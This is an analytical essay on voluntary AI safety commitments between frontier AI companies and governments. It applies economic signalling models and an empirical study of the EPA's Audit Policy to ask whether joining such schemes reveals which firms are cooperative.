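# Voluntary AI safety commitments as signals and leverage between firms and governments

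## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what they might do

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a promise or act of cooperation that an AI company offers a government without being legally required to. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made many such commitments since 2023. They have signed pledges at the White House and at international summits, let governments test their models before release, and joined an official code of practice in the European Union. The promises mostly concern models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, models that act outside their makers' control, and the theft of the models themselves.

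Governments used voluntary commitments long before AI. Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating Without Mandates*, describe several decades of voluntary programmes in which governments tried to get firms to protect the environment but let each firm find its own cheapest way. Governments have a further reason to start with promises on AI, because nobody quite knows what a good rule would require. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that lawmakers who write rules early must guess at harms that researchers have barely studied. If companies have already tried a practice, lawmakers have some evidence that a law built on it would work. Wildeford's model is aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations and federal rules later built on them.

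The weakness of voluntary measures is that they carry no penalties and often no monitoring, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A company can therefore sign, change nothing and still look responsible, and a government that collects signatures still has to work out whether companies are keeping their commitments.

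### Words, access and compliance

Researchers usually classify environmental programmes by who sets the terms. The magazine Resources, for example, uses three categories, one of which is targets that firms choose for themselves. For AI, it is more useful to classify commitments by what the firm hands over, because that largely determines how burdensome joining is and how much anyone can check.

In a public pledge, a firm only promises to do something. Wang and colleagues study a typical one, in which seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would, among other things, test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Signing such a pledge comes close to cheap talk, the economists' term for a statement that costs every kind of firm nothing, or the same small amount, to make. The pledge may later have legal consequences, though. Wildeford notes that courts deciding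 whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a promise that most of the industry keeps can become the standard by which a judge measures the rest.

In a testing agreement, a firm does more than make a statement: it gives the government access to its models. In May 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced that it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do with fewer restrictions or none. The government therefore learns something about the model, whatever the firm's motives for agreeing.

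An official code with legal effects gives a firm that signs it a recognised way to show that it complies with a law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can show compliance with the AI Act, the Union's binding AI law, by adhering to the code. A company that declines to sign the voluntary code has the same duties under the Act and has to prove in some other way that it meets them.

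### The companies and the government bodies

The same few companies appear in almost every case. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon build AI models in addition to running much larger businesses. Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry uses to train its models.

In lists of AI developers, the names xAI, SpaceX, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI all refer to Elon Musk's AI company. It began as xAI, merged with the rocket company SpaceX, and became SpaceXAI five months later, as Moon (2026) reported in July in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. By October Musk was renaming it SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. News reports use the names inconsistently.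 When company leaders met Trump at the White House in September 2026 to sign a safety accord, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, listed xAI among the signatories, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes Musk as attending for SpaceX.

In the US government, the White House collects pledges and the Commerce Department tests models through CAISI, part of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). California's legislature and the Department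 of Defense hold powers that the testing centre lacks. The legislature has passed its own AI safety laws, and the Department of Defense is a large customer. In Brussels, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### Three claims about what joining does

People who favour voluntary commitments often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

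1. Joining sorts firms. Companies that are willing to cooperate join and the others stay out, so a government can read the difference off the list of signatories.
2. Governments treat joiners differently afterwards, whether more leniently or more harshly than the firms that stayed out.
3. Commitments give one side leverage over the other, meaning the power that comes from being able to grant or withhold something the other side wants.

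The sorting claim is the most demanding. The government cannot directly observe a firm's willingness to cooperate, which is part of what economists call the firm's type. Joining reveals that willingness only if it is a costly signal, meaning that an uncooperative firm would lose more by joining than it could gain. If joining is as easy for uncooperative firms as for cooperative ones, both will join.

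A government can treat signatories differently even when signing doesn't sort cooperative firms from uncooperative ones. If four of five cooperative firms and four of five uncooperative firms sign a pledge, half of the signatories are cooperative, and so are half of the firms that stayed out, so a signature carries no information about whether a firm is cooperative. The government can still reward the eight signatories for signing by inspecting them half as often.

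A government might even have good reason to do this. Innes and Sam (2008) studied 33/50, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited firms to cut toxic pollution. The agency officially denied that it rewarded participants with lighter enforcement. Innes and Sam argue that such rewards, even if regulators promise them only implicitly, may be the best way to get firms to take part. On that account, the reward is an inducement to take part, and the regulator need not have learned anything about the firm's character.

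Convenience can also lead a government to treat companies that join differently from those that don't. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies outside the European code may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. An official could make this distinction from the paperwork the office already has, without any opinion about which companies mean well. Conversely, a government might learn a great deal from who joined and then do nothing with it.

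Governments and companies can each have leverage over the other. Governments have contracts, enforcement powers and the possibility of a stricter law. Wildeford says this implicit threat is one reason commitments can work, provided officials and the public keep paying attention. Companies have the models and much of the expertise. Under a voluntary agreement, testers see an unreleased model only if its developer provides it, and a signatory to the European code may withdraw at any time. Leverage also does not depend on commitments separating willing companies from unwilling ones. If a company signs because it fears the alternative, its signature shows that the threat was credible but reveals very little about its willingness.

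### Other reasons to join

According to a Cato Institute article on corporate environmentalism, the conventional view of pollution makes it hard to explain why firms volunteer to clean up. Cleaning up costs money, so on that view firms should avoid it until penalties force them to. Safety testing also costs money, so voluntary AI safety commitments raise the same question. One answer is that companies make these commitments to show the government that they are cooperative, and there are at least five other answers.

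The simplest reason for a company to make a voluntary commitment is goodwill, meaning that the people who run it think the measures are right and would take them even if nobody were watching. A company may also be trying to forestall regulation by acting voluntarily so that lawmakers drop, delay or weaken a binding rule. If it expects a rule whatever it does, it may join to shape that rule. At the extreme, this becomes regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Government officials may also pressure a company by letting it know, in public or in private, that refusing will have consequences. Finally, the company may already be doing what it promises, so signing earns it credit for no extra work.

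Vidovic and Khanna (2011) asked whether voluntary pollution programmes reduce emissions, or whether firms use them to benefit from cuts that were coming anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar of the first companies to sign the 2023 White House pledge, whose existing business practices seem to have fitted it better than those of later signatories.

These explanations can all be true of one company at once, but some weaken the sorting claim more than others. Goodwill is compatible with the claim, because if only well-meaning companies joined, the list of signatories would be informative even if none of them meant to send a signal. If a company was already doing what it promised, we learn something about its past conduct, but not what it would do once safety became expensive. Pressure does more damage, because if refusal is painful enough, every company signs, whatever its type.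 Forestalling regulation may be worse still, because a company that dreads regulation has at least as much reason to sign as one that would welcome it, and a government that takes the signature for goodwill could postpone a law it needs. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the new pledges might turn out to be either a building block for regulation or a blocker to it.

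Refusals are ambiguous as well. When Meta declined to sign the European code in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). A company might give these reasons because it opposes oversight or because it is cautious about legal risk.

A commitment may also become a less reliable signal over time. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford uses the case to show how easily companies withdraw from commitments. Google made that promise to the public rather than to a government, but commitments to governments face the same difficulty. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies would be better off if everyone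 were careful, but each gains by being a little less careful than its rivals. A company can therefore be sincere when it signs a commitment and behave quite differently two years later, because its competitors' actions have made the commitment harder to keep.

### Five questions for each case

Motives are hard to observe. Some of the surrounding facts are easier to get at, and five questions bring out most of what matters.

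1. Who joined, and who declined? If every company that could have joined did so, the list separates nobody from anybody.
2. What did joining cost? The figure that matters is the cost to a company that would rather not cooperate, including whatever it must stop doing, reveal or pay for.
3. What could anyone outside the company check? A promise to test a model "thoroughly" leaves little to verify, while a model delivered to a government laboratory either arrived or did not.
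4. What treatment followed? A favour to a signatory counts as differential treatment only if comparable firms outside the commitment went without it.
5. What else could explain it? A signatory that wins a government contract may simply have made the best offer, and a company that an administration punishes may have quarrelled with it over something unrelated to safety.

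## How a voluntary act can tell a regulator something: the signalling model

The cost of joining matters because a firm that would rather not cooperate can imitate any act it finds cheap. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, made this argument about employers, who must hire people before seeing how productive they are. It also applies, though imperfectly, to regulators and firms.

An employer can see some facts about an applicant that the applicant cannot change, such as age, and others that the applicant can change by spending money and effort, such as education. Spence uses the word "signal" only for the second kind. In Spence's numerical example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y in money and effort and a more productive worker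 only y/2.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker nets 2 − y\* by meeting the requirement and 1 otherwise, so they won't meet it if y\* is more than 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y\*/2 by meeting it, so they will if y\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. Employers who initially believed that more educated workers are more productive will find that this is true of the people they hire.

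The model depends on what Spence calls a critical assumption, that education costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages would choose the same amount of education, and employers could not use a diploma to judge who was more productive.

Sorting can also leave both groups of workers worse off. If the groups are the same size, employers who cannot tell them apart pay everyone 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive workers get 1. The more productive workers get 2, but their education costs them more than half a unit, which leaves them with less than 1.5.

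### A firm and a regulator

Now put a regulator in the employer's place and lenient treatment, such as fewer inspections, in the place of the higher wage. Leniency is worth B to a firm. Joining a voluntary programme costs a cooperative firm c₁ and an uncooperative firm c₂. The programme sorts firms only if

c₁ ≤ B < c₂,

so that joining at least pays for itself for a cooperative firm and loses money for an uncooperative one. Suppose that 40 of the 100 firms in an industry are cooperative and that the regulator knows this figure but not which firms they are.

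| Programme | B | c₁ | c₂ | Who joins | Chance that a joiner is cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 10 | 4 | 15 | Cooperative firms | 100% |
| Signature only | 10 | 1 | 1 | Everyone | 40% |
| Demanding, with a larger reward | 16 | 4 | 15 | Everyone | 40% |
| Demanding, with a small reward | 3 | 4 | 15 | Nobody | No joiners |

When everyone joins or nobody does, the result is pooling: all types act alike, and the regulator knows no more than it did before. Real programmes usually fall somewhere in between. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the regulator's new belief:

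P(cooperative, given that it joined) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the share of firms that are cooperative, a is the share of cooperative firms that join, and b is the share of uncooperative firms that join. If 30 of 40 cooperative firms and 15 of 60 uncooperative firms join, then 30 of the 45 joiners are cooperative, and the regulator's estimate of the probability that a joiner is cooperative rises from 40% to 67%. For a firm that stayed out, the estimate falls to 18%, because 10 of those 55 firms are cooperative. The ratio of a to b determines how much joining changes the odds that a firm is cooperative. Cooperative firms in this example are three times as likely to join, so a signature triples those odds, from 2:3 to 2:1.

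The larger reward creates a problem for governments, which like long lists of signatories. Raising B from 10 to 16 adds 60 firms to the list but removes all the information the list had provided. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2005) describes a similar effect in individuals, where rewarding a good deed makes onlookers doubt the motive.

If the reward of 16 is just an inducement to take part, as it is on Innes and Sam's account of the 33/50 programme, the regulator might keep offering it once every firm had joined. But a regulator that is lenient only because it thinks joiners are probably cooperative would stop. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, solves a closely related game whose solution fits the example. Suppose the regulator wants to be at least 60% sure that a firm is cooperative before it goes easy on it. If only cooperative firms joined,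 the regulator would be sure enough to be lenient, and the uncooperative firms would then join to gain 16 at a cost of 15. If everyone joined, its belief would fall back to 40% and the leniency would end.

Neither pattern can last, so the outcome is a mixture. About 27 of the 60 uncooperative firms join, which lowers the regulator's belief about a joiner to exactly 60%. The regulator is lenient towards joiners 15 times in 16, so joining is worth exactly 15 to an uncooperative firm, which leaves it indifferent between joining and staying out. A signature then carries some information, but less than if the reward were smaller. The game also has a solution in which the regulator never responds to joining, so nobody joins.

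### Cheap talk, and who wants leniency most

The signature that costs every firm 1 is cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk. The paper is about how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

Words alone can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. In Denicolò's model, a firm knows whether a cleaner technology is cheap or expensive to adopt, and the government does not. If the firm gained from a strict rule only when the technology was cheap, the government could ask and believe the answer. If the firm gained from the rule in either case, it would always call the technology cheap, and the government could not rely on its answer. A company that asks a government to trust it is usually in that second position, since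 nearly every company would like to be trusted, whether or not it is trustworthy.

The worked example also assumed that leniency is worth the same to every firm. In a labour market this is reasonable, because a higher wage is worth about as much to one worker as to another. It is much less plausible for regulation. A firm that cuts corners has more to fear from an inspection, so it should be willing to pay more to avoid one. If leniency is worth 10 to a cooperative firm and 20 to an uncooperative one, the uncooperative firm will happily pay the 15 that was supposed to keep it out. The condition for sorting has to become

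c₁ ≤ B₁ and B₂ < c₂,

with a separate value of leniency for each type.

Patell and Guest find the same problem between states. A state that intends to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from being thought harmless than a harmless state does, so it will match any upfront sacrifice the harmless state makes. Their case is extreme because the prize is lasting military dominance. But the problem is serious for AI regulation too, because the companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to look cooperative.

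### What checking adds

The figure of 15 for c₂ was the cost to an uncooperative firm of keeping its promise. It has another option, which is to join and then not keep it. Cheating costs the firm whatever it spends on signing, plus the chance that someone catches it multiplied by the penalty:

cost of a false pledge = s + q × P

Suppose signing costs 1 and the penalty for being caught in a false pledge is 60. If the chance of detection is 5%, a false pledge costs 1 + 3 = 4 on average, so an uncooperative firm will sign to get leniency worth 10. If the chance is 20%, a false pledge costs 13 on average and the firm won't sign. The threshold is 15%. Without checking, even a very demanding promise can be cheap talk, because only firms that meant to keep it bear its demands.

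Quek (2020) notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Spence later distinguished two kinds of signal, in 1976. Some cost the sender the same amount however the buyer responds, while others work like a contract whose final terms depend on what the buyer finds when inspecting the goods. A pledge to a regulator that can verify it is closer to such a contract.

Strong checking can also make a firm's type matter less. If the reward is again 16 and the chance of detection is 30%, cheating costs 19, more than the 15 it would cost to comply, so an uncooperative firm joins and complies. The regulator still can't tell which firms are the cooperative type, but every firm complies, which may be all it wanted.

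However, inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse cooperative firms. A 5% chance of a false accusation would raise such a firm's cost of joining from 4 to 7. A 10% chance would raise it to 10, which cancels the benefit, and at any higher rate cooperative firms would leave. Vague promises are hard to check, and they also make false accusations more likely.

### When firms can prove what they are

A firm can sometimes prove its type straight away instead of making a promise and waiting for an inspector. *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements* (González, 2011) shows that proof can then spread through an industry by itself. The regulator in González's model wants to tax each firm according to the harm done by a unit of its output, but it cannot see which firms are clean, so the best it can do is charge them all for the average harm. Clean firms then pay too much and produce less than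 they should, while dirty firms pay too little and produce more than they should. A clean firm therefore has a reason to prove how clean it is and ask for a lower rate.

In a simplified version of the model, firms' harm ranges evenly from 0 to 10 and proof is free. The regulator starts with a tax of 5, so every firm whose harm is below 5 comes forward. The remaining firms have an average harm of 7.5, and the regulator raises their tax to match. Firms with harm between 5 and 7.5 are now overpaying, so they come forward too. The average among the rest rises to 8.75, then to 9.375, and so on until every firm has proved its type. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, the regulator would treat a firm that stayed silent as the dirtiest in the industry.

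If proof costs 1, a firm comes forward only if it saves at least that much in tax. At a tax of 5, firms with harm up to 4 do so, and the average harm among the rest becomes 7. Firms with harm up to 6 then come forward, which raises the average to 8. The steps keep shrinking, and the process stops once firms with harm up to 8 have come forward. The silent firms, with harm between 8 and 10, pay a tax of 9. A firm at exactly 8 would save 1 by proving its harm, which equals the cost of proof. A firm at 8.5 overpays by 0.5, which is less than proof would cost.

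Unravelling stops where x = (x + 10)/2 − k, where k is the cost of proof, which gives x = 10 − 2k. Even small costs matter. If proof costs 2, two fifths of the firms stay silent, and if it costs 5, they all do.

González's model has two periods. Firms can prove their type in the first, but the regulator can tax them only in the second. The regulator cannot credibly threaten silent firms with an enormous tax, because it would have good reason to back down if few firms came forward.

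The argument depends on two conditions. The regulator must eventually be able to coerce firms, or there would be no tax to escape. Firms must also be able to prove their type, because otherwise they would all claim to be the cleanest.

Both conditions look doubtful for AI. A company that refuses to let a government test its models faces nothing like the rising tax unless a law, or the serious prospect of one, backs the request. Proof is also difficult. Testers can establish whether a particular model helps with a cyberattack, but a company would find it much harder to prove how it will behave when a safety measure threatens to delay a profitable product. That behaviour is closer to what a government means by willingness to cooperate.

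Even where both conditions hold, more participation can leave society worse off. In the simplified example, the firm whose harm is exactly 5 correctly paid a tax of 5 before anyone came forward. Once cleaner firms have proved how clean they are, it faces a tax of 9 and spends 1 on proof to get back to 5. That spending makes sense for the firm but benefits no one else. González describes such firms as parasitic on a bargain that makes sense only between the regulator and the cleanest firms.

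In González's worked example, total welfare over the two periods is 8 without a voluntary agreement. If proof costs about a quarter of the product's price, only the cleanest quarter of firms seek it, and welfare falls to about 6.6 by González's formula. If proof is cheap enough, welfare rises above 8. So a voluntary scheme that makes firms document their safety work could waste effort if the documents are expensive and barely change how the government treats most of the firms that file them.

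The pressure on silent firms does not always grow as others come forward. González gives a case in which the regulator is unsure whether the industry as a whole is mostly clean or mostly dirty, and the first few firms to come forward settle the question. If the industry turns out to be mostly clean, the regulator worries less about the silent firms too. Their tax drops from one half of the maximum to about a third, and many of them have less reason to come forward than before.

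### What exactly the firm reveals

So far "cooperative" has stood for whatever trait the regulator cares about. In practice, joining may reveal a quite different trait, and in several models of pollution control, firms volunteer without any goodwill.

In Denicolò's model, two competing firms can each use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. One firm has an advantage with the clean technology, perhaps because it holds the patents. The government would like to require the clean technology if it is cheap enough, but it doesn't know the cost and, without evidence, expects it to be too high to justify a requirement. So the advantaged firm adopts the clean technology voluntarily. The government concludes that the cost is low and requires both firms to use it. The advantaged firm comes out ahead because its own costs rise less than its rival's.

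How well this works as a signal depends on how much the firm cares about the period after the rule arrives.

- If the firm cares little about that period, it never volunteers, because the early expense outweighs the later gain.
- If it cares somewhat more, it volunteers only when the technology really is cheap, and the government learns the truth.
- If it cares a great deal, it is tempted to volunteer even when the technology is expensive, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

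In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, a firm is tempted to mislead the regulator when profits after the rule count for more than 1.65 times as much as profits before it. The same problem arises in Spence's model when the reward is larger, since a large enough reward leads the wrong type to imitate the right one.

Denicolò offers two real cases that fit. In 1992 California's air regulator adopted strict new standards for petrol. The industry association fought them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base its standards on it. In the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont left an alliance of firms that made ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons and began lobbying for tighter limits on them. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained a good deal of market power when the limits came. Both cases show that a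 firm can volunteer, and even ask for regulation, because regulation will hurt its competitors. They don't prove that either firm was signalling, since both may have had several reasons for acting.

*A signaling motive for self-regulation in the shadow of coercion* (Heyes, 2005) makes almost the opposite prediction about who volunteers. In its model, the firms that regulate themselves are those with high compliance costs. They expect a future rule and want the regulator to know how much it would hurt them, so that it will treat them leniently. Their performance may then get worse after regulation arrives, because they no longer have that reason to make the effort.

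Heyes and González disagree because they assume firms expect different kinds of rule. If the regulator will tax every firm at the average, clean firms overpay, so they are the ones with a reason to identify themselves. If it will instead require every firm to cut pollution by the same amount, González explains, the burden is heaviest on firms that find cutting expensive. Those are presumably the dirtiest firms, so they are the ones that want special treatment. A regulator looking at a list of volunteers could therefore be seeing the best firms or the worst ones, depending on which rule the firms expected.

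Firms with low costs may even have a reason to hide them. Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* considers a firm that could clean up cheaply. Doing a lot voluntarily makes regulation less likely. But if regulation comes anyway, the regulator knows that this firm can comply cheaply and may enforce the rule strictly against it, so the firm may prefer to do very little and look like the other firms. In the earlier notation, the B that such a firm expects from revealing its low costs could be negative.

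An AI company that volunteers for government testing might therefore be revealing any of several things. It may care about safety, or it may already have a large testing team and know that smaller rivals do not. It may expect a binding rule to be particularly painful and want some understanding in advance. Even when a company has low costs and no goodwill, the government learns that the measure is affordable, at least for that company, but it learns nothing about the company's goodwill. Similarly, on Spence's account, education can be a good signal for some jobs but not for others.

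### Four kinds of cost, applied to AI

A government interpreting a company's commitment can also ask when the company bears the cost, and whether its later conduct changes that cost. Quek uses these two questions to divide costly signals between countries into four kinds. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the scheme to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The examples below are CSET's.

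| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At the start | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, often bit by bit | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, the sender can earn the cost back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

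A public safety pledge ties a company's hands, so its cost is the false-pledge cost worked out above, which depends on whether anyone will notice a breach and what will happen if they do. CSET describes the possible penalties for backing down as political, reputational or monetary. For most AI pledges the monetary penalty is small, so the main deterrent is damage to the company's reputation.

Testing facilities are mostly a sunk cost. Building them suggests that a company takes testing seriously, but the money is gone whether or not the company acts on the results. Patell and Guest think sunk costs are a poor way for a state to show restraint because spending money today doesn't change what the state will want to do tomorrow.

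Letting a government test each new model combines several of these costs, as Quek says real signals usually do. The company spends staff time on every model, which is an instalment cost. It also accepts the risk that testers will find something embarrassing. That risk is larger for a company with something to hide, so granting access, unlike signing a commitment, creates a difference between c₁ and c₂. The difference could still be small if the company chooses which models to submit, or if the testers do not disclose bad results.

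Holding back a product can cost far more than any of these. Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the choice lost the company its lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. A company that cared only about market share would presumably have found that loss harder to accept, which is what a costly signal requires. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known at the time how large the loss would be, and companies also delay products because they aren't sure the products are good enough.

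Misreadings like this are easy to make. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. An unintentional signal can still be informative. Employers can learn from the degrees of Spence's students even if the students do not think of themselves as signalling when they go to university.

Reducible costs are less familiar in AI policy. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its commitment. An AI company could in principle do the same with a large deposit that it would get back after keeping its promises for several years. The commitment would not rely on reputation, because the company would have money at stake. Somebody would still have to decide whether the company had kept its promises, and the deposit would have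 to be larger than what the company could gain by breaking them.

Quek also ran experiments on which kinds of cost people find convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatens war over territory. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and the size of that cost, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked how likely the country was to carry the threat out. The average answers, on a scale from 0 to 6, were as follows.

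| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was more convincing than no cost for only one of the four kinds, reducible costs. Quek's explanation for the other three is that a weak signal may show that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one. For instalment costs, even the difference between a high cost and none was small enough to be due to chance.

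The comparison between kinds is less reliable than the comparison within each kind, because the scores for a threat with no cost differ by more than a point between experiments, which suggests that the wording mattered. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary wars, and a regulator with records on each company might judge differently. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a pledge with a trivial cost should impress a government more than a plain statement does.

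Signalling models usually assume that the sender's type is fixed, which is a problem for every kind of costly signal. Patell and Guest point out that a state's type can change, because the people in charge change and so do their aims. An AI company's type may also change if it gets new leaders or investors, or comes under pressure from rivals. Patell and Guest's partial remedy for states is continuing diplomacy, which gives other countries fresh evidence about whether intentions have shifted. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is access that the government renews with every model, so that it can compare what the company allows now with what it allowed before.

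## The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA began in December 1995 to reduce or waive penalties for firms that found, reported and fixed their own violations of environmental law. The policy is probably the closest empirical test of the signalling model, because firms chose whether to report, reporting carried some risk, and researchers later obtained records of how the firms performed and how often inspectors visited them.

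### What firms do and what they get

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists nine conditions for the full reward. A firm must discover the violation through an audit of its own operations or a similar systematic review, not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days and before EPA announces an inspection. It must then repair any harm, usually within 60 days, prevent a recurrence, and give EPA any documents it requests. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm or broke an earlier order.

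One part of a fine for breaking environmental law takes back the money the firm saved by not complying, and the rest is punishment. A firm that meets all nine conditions escapes the punitive part, and a firm that meets all but the first gets 75% off it. If no actual harm has occurred, EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that acted in good faith. The firm is still supposed to pay back what it saved, because otherwise it could skip a required test, confess later and keep the money. In practice, EPA has tried to recover those savings in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*.

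EPA never promised to inspect firms less often if they disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. Stafford reports that when a commenter on an early version asked the agency to take audits into account in its enforcement, EPA replied that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". EPA went slightly further in its *Audit Policy Interpretive Guidance* (1997), which Toffel and Short quote in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008). The agency wrote that it might, at its own discretion, give facilities that audit themselves lower priority for inspection. The US workplace safety regulator, by contrast, exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Program from routine inspections.

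### Why a confession costs more than a signature

A firm that signs a code of conduct mostly gets good publicity. Toffel and Short argue that reporting a violation demands more of a firm, because it needs internal controls good enough to find violations and has to tell a regulator that it has broken the law.

Telling the regulator about a violation could sort cooperative firms from uncooperative ones because it risks drawing an inspection. Suppose that disclosing a small violation raises the chance of an inspection by ten percentage points. A firm with nothing else wrong loses some staff time if the inspector comes. For a firm hiding a problem that would bring a $500,000 fine, the added risk amounts to an average loss of $50,000. The uncooperative firm therefore loses more by disclosing, as the sorting condition requires.

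Most voluntary programmes create no such gap, and Toffel and Short think regulators are partly to blame. Agencies want many participants, so they make joining easy and advertise the benefits. EPA promoted its WasteWise programme as free and flexible, and a firm could join by filling in a short online form, with no further investment. Members of another EPA programme, Performance Track, received marketing help, including posters, flags and vehicle signs, regardless of their later results. Easy membership attracts more firms but removes most of joining's value as a signal.

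Confessing under the Audit Policy may have cost firms little. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms reported with those that EPA found through its ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. More than 90% of self-reported violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. This is partly because EPA waives only the punitive part of a fine, so the discount is worth most when the firm saved little by breaking the rule, as with a late form. Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the possibility that firms confess to small violations to discourage inspections or distract regulators from larger ones.

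EPA made disclosure easier in 2015 by opening an online reporting system, and disclosures have risen by 75%, according to Winston & Strawn. More than half of them concern a law that requires firms to report on hazardous chemicals. In 2022 EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, warned that some online disclosures did not seem to meet the policy's conditions (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System*). The agency also lacked the controls to screen disclosures for criminal conduct or imminent hazards, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Audit Policy Update* (2022).

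Disclosing a violation is much less risky for a company if nobody reads the disclosure closely than if an inspector studies it, so results from the policy's early years may not hold for the online system. Some risk remains, and *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) advises companies to consider having lawyers manage their audits so that the findings stay confidential.

### How Toffel and Short compared facilities

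Toffel and Short asked whether facilities that reported their own violations later performed better, and whether regulators then inspected them less often. They studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and used EPA records to identify those that had reported violations under the Audit Policy.

Toffel and Short built a matched sample because comparing self-reporters with all other facilities would have been misleading. Earlier research had found that facilities were more likely to self-report if they had recently been under heavy scrutiny, and inspectors might have reduced that scrutiny even without a self-report.

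1. For each self-reporter, they looked for facilities in the same industry that had not self-reported.
2. They kept only those with exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the confession. Together with industry, that made seven criteria.
3. They dropped any self-reporter that had no match. This left 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had self-reported, or about 28 comparison facilities for each self-reporter.
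4. They followed each group from two years before the confession to five years after it, and compared the changes.

Economists call the last step difference-in-differences. If accidents fall by five at the self-reporters and by three at the comparison facilities, the method attributes only two of the five to self-reporting. Toffel and Short's statistical model also removed the effect of any facility characteristic that stayed constant, such as location.

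Toffel and Short measured inspections by counting those made under the Clean Air Act each year. To measure performance, they counted "one-time releases", meaning toxic chemicals that a facility released or sent away because of something outside normal production, such as a ruptured tank. The official definition also covers clean-up work and natural disasters, so not every release was an accident. They chose this measure because audits can plausibly prevent such events. A New Jersey regulator gave them the example of storage tanks, which need a surrounding barrier large enough to hold the contents if the tank bursts. An audit can check that the barrier is sound.

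### What happened after firms confessed

The changes below are relative to matched facilities that did not confess. A facility had a clean record if regulators had not cited it in the year of the confession or the two years before, and a poor record otherwise.

| Outcome | All self-reporters | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time toxic releases per year | Down 20% | Down 23% | Down 7%, which could easily be chance |
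| Inspections per year | Down 17% | Down 23% | No detectable change |

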